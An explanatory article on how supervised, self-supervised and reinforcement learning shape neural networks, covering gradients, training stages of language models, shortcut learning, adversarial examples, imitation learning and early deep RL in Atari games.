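# What machine learning and reinforcement learning training make AI systems able and unable to do

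## How training shapes a network

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots and agents that write software, are neural networks. A neural network uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A network's abilities and mistakes depend heavily on the training signal, which is the information it receives in training. This signal comes in three main forms: labels that people attach to examples, the next piece of the data itself, and a reward for what the network did.

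### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers it uses in the multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that its largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process any one token. A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them automatically.

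The adjustment needs a measure of how far the outputs are from the target. This is the loss, a single number that training lowers. For each parameter, a computer can work out how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little, and the list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small distance against its slope, computes the gradient again on fresh data, and moves again:

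$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is all the parameters, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The open language model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens in batches of about 17 million, or about 420,000 steps. Its loss dropped sharply early on and then fell slowly for the rest of the run.

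The designers' intentions enter this procedure only through the loss and the data, so any function that scores well is acceptable. An example from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this, though the paper uses it for another purpose. On an intelligence test, a person must give the number that follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, from the rule $2k$. But the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its fifth value is 58. Infinitely many rules fit, because $2k + c(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$ produces the four given numbers for every value of $c$ (the paper's polynomial is the case $c = 2$).

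On the four examples, all these rules have zero loss and zero gradient, so gradient descent stops at whichever one it reaches. Which one it reaches depends on factors other than the data, such as the network's architecture, its random starting point, the order of the examples and the step size. In practice these tend to favour fairly smooth and simple functions, which is presumably a large part of why trained networks work on new inputs at all. Good performance on inputs that were absent from training is called generalization. Engineers usually check for it by holding some examples back. But if the held-back examples also come from the first four positions, a network that would go on to answer 58 still gets a perfect score.

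### The three signals as formulas

A network that chooses among options computes a score for each, called a logit, and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A model viewed as choosing actions this way is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of output $y$ given input $x$.

In supervised learning, people supply the output that they want for each input. In self-supervised learning the data supply it: the model sees the first part of a text and the target is the token that really came next. Both use the same loss, cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target:

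$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

A model that gives the target a probability of 1 has zero loss on that example, while one that gives it a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Instella-MoE ended its training run with a loss of roughly 1.7 per token, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 18% for the token that followed.

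Reinforcement learning (RL) has no target output. The model produces an attempt, one complete try at the task, and a grader returns a reward $r$, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then tries to raise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The difficulty is that the grader offers no slope. A test suite that rejects a program gives no indication of which small change to the parameters would have produced a better one. What rescues the method is a piece of calculus. The average is a sum of probabilities times rewards, the rewards do not depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So

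$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The policy gradient method samples attempts from the model, grades them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Only the policy needs to be differentiated, and the samples are used to estimate the average over possible attempts. Most implementations replace the raw reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus what the model usually gets, so that worse-than-usual attempts become less likely. Subtracting a suitable average leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

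### One question, four answers

To compare how strongly each signal raises the score of a correct answer, suppose a model can give four answers to a question, A to D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and that D is correct.

Take the label first. With softmax, the log-probability of D is its score minus a term that all the scores share:

$$\log P_D = z_D - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_D$ gives $1 - P_D = 1 - 0.01 = 0.99$. The derivative with respect to any other score is minus that answer's probability. Li (2025) states this rule in general form in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* and notes that the derivatives always add up to zero, so the other answers together lose as much score as one answer gains.

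Only D receives a reward, so the expected reward is $P_D$, which is 0.01. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm's gradient is 0.99, as before. The gradient for D is therefore $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$.

| Answer | Probability | Push from a label | Push from expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.0070 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.0020 |
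| C | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.0009 |
| D (correct) | 0.01 | +0.99 | +0.0099 |

Both signals move the scores in the same direction, but the reward moves them a hundredth as much. If the scores move by exactly these amounts, one step with the label raises the probability of D from 1% to about 4.3%, and one step on expected reward raises it to about 1.015%.

The average push is 0.0099, a hundredth of the push from the label, because the model gives the correct answer, D, only once in 100 attempts on average. When it gives A, B or C, the reward is zero and, without the advantage correction, nothing changes. An attempt that gives D gets a push of 0.99, the same as from the label. A group of 16 attempts contains no correct answer about 85% of the time.

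Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, put this in general terms: the label-style gradient is the expected-reward gradient divided by $p$, the chance of success. At $p = 0.5$ the difference is a factor of two and hardly matters. On hard problems it is enormous. They propose to recover some of it by dividing the summed update by the number of successful attempts and not by the number of all attempts. On their formulas, 16 attempts at $p = 0.01$ would strengthen the average push about 15 times, still well short of 100, since no reweighting can help a group without a single success. (GRPO, a widely used RL method, multiplies the push by about 10 at this success rate, going by the formula in *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026).)

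The sampling weight also matters when several answers are right. Suppose the grader accepts B as well as D, so the expected reward is 0.21. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula for the push on an answer as its probability times its advantage. This is $0.20 \times 0.79 = 0.158$ for B and $0.01 \times 0.79 = 0.0079$ for D. The answers are equally good, but B gets twenty times the push because the model was already twenty times as likely to choose it.

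Rewards can still be more useful than labels, because they require only a way to check an answer, not somebody who already knows it. The example also treats the four scores as independent. In a real network they all depend on the same parameters, so training on one question also changes the answers to many others, which can make them better or worse.

### On-policy data and distribution shift

Cross-entropy and the policy gradient are closely related. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites cross-entropy as a policy gradient in which the correct token earns a reward equal to one divided by its probability and every other token earns zero. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, writing a form of RL as cross-entropy on the model's own successful attempts. In this view, much of the difference between the methods is where their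 data come from.

Training is on-policy when it uses the model's own current attempts. Human-written text, demonstrations and the outputs of another model are off-policy. In practice, large RL systems are often slightly off-policy, because they generate attempts with a copy of the model that is some updates behind. Off-policy successes can still be useful, and Song and colleagues fit them with the same loss, but the resulting update is generally not the one that most directly raises the current model's success rate.

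A second difference is which situations the model practises in. A language model writing an answer, or an agent working through a task, has to continue from its own earlier output. Someone else's demonstration contains the situations the demonstrator got into, which may not include the ones the model's mistakes lead to. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift.

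*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes two language models, each with a small add-on that drafts several tokens ahead so that the main network can check the whole draft at once. NVIDIA trained Lightning's add-on in the standard way, always giving it the correct internal states. In use, the add-on works from a mixture that includes states it produced itself a moment earlier. This mismatch compounds with each drafted token, so the main network accepts fewer of the later tokens. For Super, NVIDIA mixed the add-on's own earlier states into its training inputs, and acceptance improved significantly.

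Shift can also come from the software around a task. An agent reaches its tools through a harness, the program that passes along its commands and returns the results, and harnesses differ in their instructions and formats. NVIDIA gave two versions of Nemotron 3.5 Super identical fine-tuning, but first trained one of them on an extra 65 billion tokens of software data, including agent sessions from a range of harnesses. Under the Codex harness, the version without the extra data scored 48.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and the version with it scored 61.8%. The extra data taught other things too, so familiarity with harnesses does not explain the whole gain. Still, a low score under one harness is weak evidence that a model cannot fix the bugs.

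### How a current language model comes together

The four-answer example largely explains why language models do not start with RL. An untrained model choosing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer on average once in $10^{50}$ attempts, so in practice there would be nothing to reward. Developers therefore start with training signals that supply the target and turn to reward once the model sometimes succeeds.

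The first and broadest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large text collection. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open model, reports up to 5.9 trillion. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but has not been tuned to follow instructions. Some developers use a technique called distillation, in which the model learns to match the full set of probabilities from a larger, finished model instead of the single correct token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an on-device model pretrained this way.

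Mid-training continues the prediction task of pretraining on selected data, usually in much smaller amounts (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3). *ZGCM-1* (2026) defines it as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, explain why the stage is used for software agents. Pretraining typically uses passages of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, whereas a code repository with its history can run to hundreds of thousands, and pretraining text contains almost no records of agents at work. Leaving all of this to fine-tuning, the next stage, has a drawback, because very long fine-tuning can reduce how much RL improves the model afterwards.

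Their mixture was mostly natural material such as repositories and proposed code changes, with 20% repeated pretraining data and 10% agent sessions. In a trial with 100 billion tokens, the mixture raised the score on a multilingual set of bug-fixing tasks from 55.9% to 59.6% after identical fine-tuning, but only to 57.1% without the agent sessions. The agent sessions, which most resembled the eventual use, therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain on this test. The team also left the tools' replies out of the loss and trained only on the agent's own turns, because including the replies made the results worse.

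The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the network on chosen example answers. It uses cross-entropy loss again, computed on the answer but not the prompt. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The reward is a model's prediction of human ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it comes from a program that checks the result in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

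| Stage | Data | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very large general text collection | Next token |
| Mid-training | Selected text, code, some agent sessions | Next token |
| SFT | Chosen example answers | Tokens of the example answer |
| RL | The model's own attempts | Reward |

Real pipelines are more complicated than the table. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, points out that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, alternated between SFT and RL, and that its second round of SFT used the best outputs from the first round of RL. DeepSeek-V4's developers used SFT and RL to train a separate specialist model for each field, then trained one new model to match the specialists' probabilities on text the new model had written (on-policy distillation).

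The stages may not need to be separate. In a controlled experiment, Song and colleagues mixed the sources in one continuous run and got higher accuracy on reasoning puzzles than the staged order did with the same total computation. Their model had 124 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

### Abstract definitions of intelligence

There is an older and quite different way to reason about what machines can do, which starts from a definition of ideal intelligence. The best-known version is Legg and Hutter's. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they make this exact:

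$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the simplest environments count most. This weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

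The definition separates breadth from skill. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards, because chess is one complex environment among infinitely many. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The definition therefore specifies precisely what "better at everything" could mean and what an agent without limits on computation could achieve.

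It is much less use for predicting the outcome of a training run. The formula takes a finished agent as its input. The training data, the loss and the parameters appear nowhere in it, and Legg and Hutter explicitly place no limits on the agent's internal workings. Two systems with the same total could fail in entirely different places. AIXI is no better as a guide to real networks, since it prefers short hypotheses by construction: given 2, 4, 6, 8 it would lean towards 10. Plain gradient descent on a loss contains no such term, and what a particular network does with the fifth number is something to find out by experiment. (Whether Occam's razor deserves its place even in the definition is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to it.)

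The measure is also hard to use in practice, because no program can compute $K$ exactly and the ranking of agents can change with the choice of the reference computer on which $K$ measures program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter respond that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, and the definition is still sound even though nobody can check for every regularity. That defence seems right, but to predict whether a network trained on bug fixes in Python will cope with bugs in Rust, it is more useful to examine the training data and the loss, and to test the network on Rust.

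## Learning from labelled examples, 2012 to 2017

Labels were the first of the three signals to dominate the field. The turning point was a 2012 competition based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. For each test photograph, a program could make five guesses from 1,000 categories. Its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winning network, now known as AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%.

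*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Its convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position in the image, so a pattern learned in one corner can also be recognised in another. Older vision systems relied on features that engineers had designed, such as colour histograms, whereas AlexNet learned its features from the labels. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton credit AlexNet with the rapid adoption of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) in computer vision. Hinton was assessing his own work, but the field did adopt deep learning.

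The same method worked on other tasks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described deep networks as the state of the art in speech recognition as well as vision. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists translation and the detection of cancer in X-rays among the later successes. For speech, the label is a transcript, and for translation, it is a human translator's sentence. People can do these tasks without being able to explain how, so rules are hard to write but examples are comparatively easy to collect. The drawback is that a label gives only the answer, so the network may learn any way of reaching it.

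### Memorizing random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how freely a network can fit its data. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one, so there was no relationship between image and label to learn. They then trained several standard networks on this data without changing any other settings.

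One network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78%, or chance level, on the test photographs. When trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test photographs. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels, and the CIFAR-10 networks could also fit labels attached to random noise instead of photographs.

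Memorization is possible because every photograph differs from the others in some detail, and a network with enough parameters can tie the assigned label to such details. "Enough" turns out to be modest. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with two layers and $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers, so about 103,000 parameters would do. (The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, not that gradient descent will find them, but the experiments suggest that it often does.)

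This ruled out a popular explanation of why networks generalize, that they are too limited to fit arbitrary labels and so have to find a real pattern. It also means that a perfect training score is not evidence that a network has found one. Another proposed explanation was regularization, the use of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. But turning off the two techniques in the CIFAR-10 test, random cropping and a penalty on large parameters, lowered test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The puzzle remains, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the observation that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it has no simple class of models to choose from.

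### Shortcuts

Held-back examples reveal memorization but not shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in training but not in general. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape.

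Nothing in the training data favoured shape over location. A rule that counted white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. The outcome depended partly on the architecture: Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut. But convolutional networks take others. They can miss a cow on a beach because most cows in their training photographs stood on grass, and can label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. (Agents trained by reward can fail in a related way, known as goal misgeneralization.)

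The best-documented case comes from *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

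On new scans, the network had an AUC of 0.931 for the two hospitals together, but 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 for NIH alone. The combined figure was higher because the network could also improve its ranking by recognizing which hospital a scan came from. Ranking scans only by hospital, without using the image, already gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of scans from both. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH scan were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

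At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.815, down from 0.931 on the internal test. It is not clear that the shortcut caused the drop. Networks trained on a single hospital had AUCs of only 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, and all the Indiana figures are imprecise because the data there included only 39 pneumonia cases. So combining the hospitals did not clearly make the network worse in Indiana, but it did make the internal test score a poor guide to the network's performance elsewhere.

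In a controlled experiment, Zech and colleagues drew equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
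| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital gave no information about the label, the internal score predicted the external score almost exactly. When it gave a lot, the internal score rose and the external score tended to fall. The training procedure worked as designed in every case, since using the hospital to predict the label lowers the loss on these data.

Designers who know the shortcut can sometimes train against it. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, made a classifier insensitive to whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front or from the back, and it did better at outside hospitals. But someone has to suspect the right feature first. A network could already tell two Mount Sinai departments apart with 100% accuracy, but Zech and colleagues had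 to look through the images to learn that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. More data of the same kind does not help much, because a larger collection can contain the same correlations.

### Adversarial examples

People can at least see grass and metal tokens. Szegedy and colleagues found that networks also respond to patterns that people can hardly see. They took a photograph that a network classified correctly, kept the parameters fixed, and changed the pixels instead. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network $f$ give that label:

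$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, the typical change was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changes this small made the network label a range of photographs "ostrich". An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. One network had 51% accuracy on handwritten digits that random noise had made hardly readable, but 0% on digits with adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

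Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions, which add up many small effects. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker moves each number by 1/255 of its range in whichever direction raises the wrong answer's score, the effects add up. In a linear model, the total equals the effect of moving about 12 numbers of average influence across their full range.

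This explains how small changes can have large effects, but not what the network is responding to. Szegedy and colleagues had also found that an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another, even one trained on different images, which is odd if the weakness is an accident of one training run. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes alter real features of the data, ones that do predict the label but that people don't notice. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

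$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Training on ordinary labels treats such features the same as robust ones, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

In the main experiment, researchers altered each training photograph slightly so that an existing network misclassified it, then relabelled the photograph with the network's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

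On CIFAR-10, the network scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, where chance is 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. Traces of visible features might have leaked into the altered pictures, so a second version gave every category one fixed wrong label. Anything the network learned from visible features would then lower its test score, but it still scored 43.7%. That is hard to explain unless the invisible changes contain real information about the categories. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar features.

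Later work showed that some adversarial examples instead exploit quirks of a single network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of an attacked network from different random starting points. A change that also affects the copies presumably alters a feature of the data, while one that affects only the original exploits a quirk of that network. A sizable share of the smallest successful changes exploited quirks, while larger ones mostly altered features. Changes that exploited quirks were also easier to undo. The team made some examples designed not to transfer to other networks, and after random cropping, rotation and recolouring, the attacked network gave the correct answer again for about 86% of them, compared with 4.5% of standard adversarial examples.

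The main defence is adversarial training, which replaces the loss on each image with the loss on its worst permitted alteration:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} \; L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Crawford and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way keeps 61.6% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per number, but that changes of around 32/255 can manipulate its features again. The defence also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, and *Ignition Phase* (2025) still describes this drop as common. Such a drop would be expected if the defence stops the network from using some features that help it classify images, although Ilyas and colleagues construct a case where one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

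Cleaning the data has proved a weak substitute. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features and got some robustness from ordinary training on it. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network had 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, and they found that non-robust features remained in the cleaned images. Sensitivity to small deliberate changes therefore remains a failure in 2026, even for image classifiers on a small and very familiar dataset.

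### New test sets and equally accurate models

A classifier's accuracy can fall even when nobody attacks it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo-sharing site, a similar period of uploads and the same kind of paid annotators. The best network's first-guess accuracy fell from 83% on the original test set to 72% on the new one, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance variation would account for only about one percentage point in a sample of this size.

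The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, which is evidence that the drop did not come from researchers tuning their networks to the old test set over the years. If it had, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each extra point on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder, and they could recover almost exactly the old scores by selecting only the easiest candidates. So the competition had measured real progress, but the absolute accuracy depended on details of how people had picked the photographs.

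A stable ranking on a near-copy of the original test is reassuring only for uses that resemble the test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied uses that differ from the test. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores.

A model with two weights, which predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, shows the mechanism. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal the correct answer in all the training data, every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so their difference stays at its random starting value. A run that starts with a difference of 0.4 ends at weights 0.7 and 0.3, and a run that starts at −0.4 ends at 0.3 and 0.7. No test on similar data can distinguish the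 two resulting models, but on an input where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first predicts 0.7 and the second predicts 0.3.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized systems for photographs, medical images, language and health records. They trained each system several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. Then they ran stress tests, for example on corrupted images or particular groups of patients. In all the applications, models with equivalent scores on the ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests.

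This problem differs from the pneumonia network's. There, knowing the hospital improved predictions on the training distribution, so we would expect the network to use that information in every training run. In an underspecified pipeline, a good model may be available without any loss of accuracy, but whether the developer gets it depends on the random seed. A suitable stress test can identify it.

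### Imitating actions

Labels can also teach a system to act. In imitation learning, the input is a situation, such as the view from a car, and the label is what an expert did in it. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is also imitation learning. The main difficulty is again distribution shift, because the system's own mistakes lead to situations that the demonstrations don't contain. A driver who never leaves the lane provides no examples of how to get back into it, so a system trained on that driver tends to drift further once it has drifted a little.

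Two robotics researchers, Ross and Bagnell, had put a limit on the damage in 2010, before AlexNet. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Let $J$ be the total cost of a task of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. If the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, then

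$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

If the expert makes no mistakes and each of the learner's mistakes counts as 1, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps gives a bound of $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ mistakes, or one at every step. If errors did not compound, the expected number would be $100 \times 0.01 = 1$.

In the worst case, the learner always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right in the situations the expert would reach. Its error rate on the demonstrations is 1 in 100, yet in use it goes wrong immediately and may never return to a familiar situation. If each step instead has a 1% chance of error and every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the expected number of mistakes is about 37. That is fewer than 100, but far more than the 1 that the error rate on the demonstrations would suggest.

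More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Training it on more of a human player's laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner had no examples of what to do when right up against one, and it often got stuck there.

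Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects labels in the situations that the learner actually reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

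After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the situations it causes itself, provided that some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert well across the collected data. The bound for such a policy is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $u = 1$, the earlier example allows 1 extra mistake and not 100. In the racing game, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. It also helped in reading handwritten words, where the program uses its guess for one letter to predict the next: 85.5% of letters were right, against 83.6% when training had always supplied the correct previous letter.

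The same argument applies to robots that learn from demonstrations, such as those recorded while a person steers a robot arm by remote control. People naturally record smooth, successful demonstrations, which contain the fewest examples of recovering from mistakes. DAgger is harder to use with robots than in a game, because someone has to let the robot go wrong and then provide the right action, often without controlling the robot at the time. In one practical variant, the operator takes over when the robot is in trouble, and the robot is trained on the corrections.

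But no amount of such data removes the factor $u$. An expert can bring a robot arm that is slightly off course back in a step or two, so $u$ is small, but even an expert cannot undo dropping a glass. In the worst case, a single error makes the learner fail at every remaining step, so $u$ is about $T$ and the bound is again $T^2 \epsilon$. In tasks like that, the learner has to avoid making any mistake, and with an error rate of 1% per step it makes at least one in about 63% of 100-step attempts.

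## Learning by reward in games and simulators, 2013 to 2019

A system that learns by reward doesn't need demonstrations, but it has to find good actions by trying them, often millions of times. Games suit this training because a computer can run them quickly and they already have scores. Between 2013 and 2019, games produced reinforcement learning's best-known successes and some clear examples of how it fails.

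### Atari games from pixels

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained convolutional networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1980s. Each network received the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the changes in the score, but no description of the rules or the objects on the screen. The researchers used the same architecture and settings for all seven games but trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

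The method is called DQN, for deep Q-network. Its network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward still to come if the player takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ (a little below 1) for each step of delay. Correct values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

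Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next situation. DQN computes the right-hand side with an earlier version of its network, uses the result as a training target, and reduces the squared difference between this target and the current estimate.

Suppose a player scores one point after the third of three moves, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The network first learns that the third move is worth 1. The target for the second move then becomes $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and later the target for the first becomes 0.81. An action can therefore get credit for a point scored much later.

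Because the targets come from the network's own estimates, errors can compound. The current estimates also determine which data the network trains on next. If moving left looks best, for example, most of the new data comes from the left of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore used experience replay, which stores the last million frames and trains on random samples from them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without it. To discover new actions, DQN at first moved entirely at random, and the share of random moves fell to 10% over the first million frames. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

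### The self-play loop

In a two-player game, a program can practise against itself. TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level in backgammon this way two decades before DQN, but early attempts to repeat its success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Many researchers came to think backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead players into a wide range of positions.

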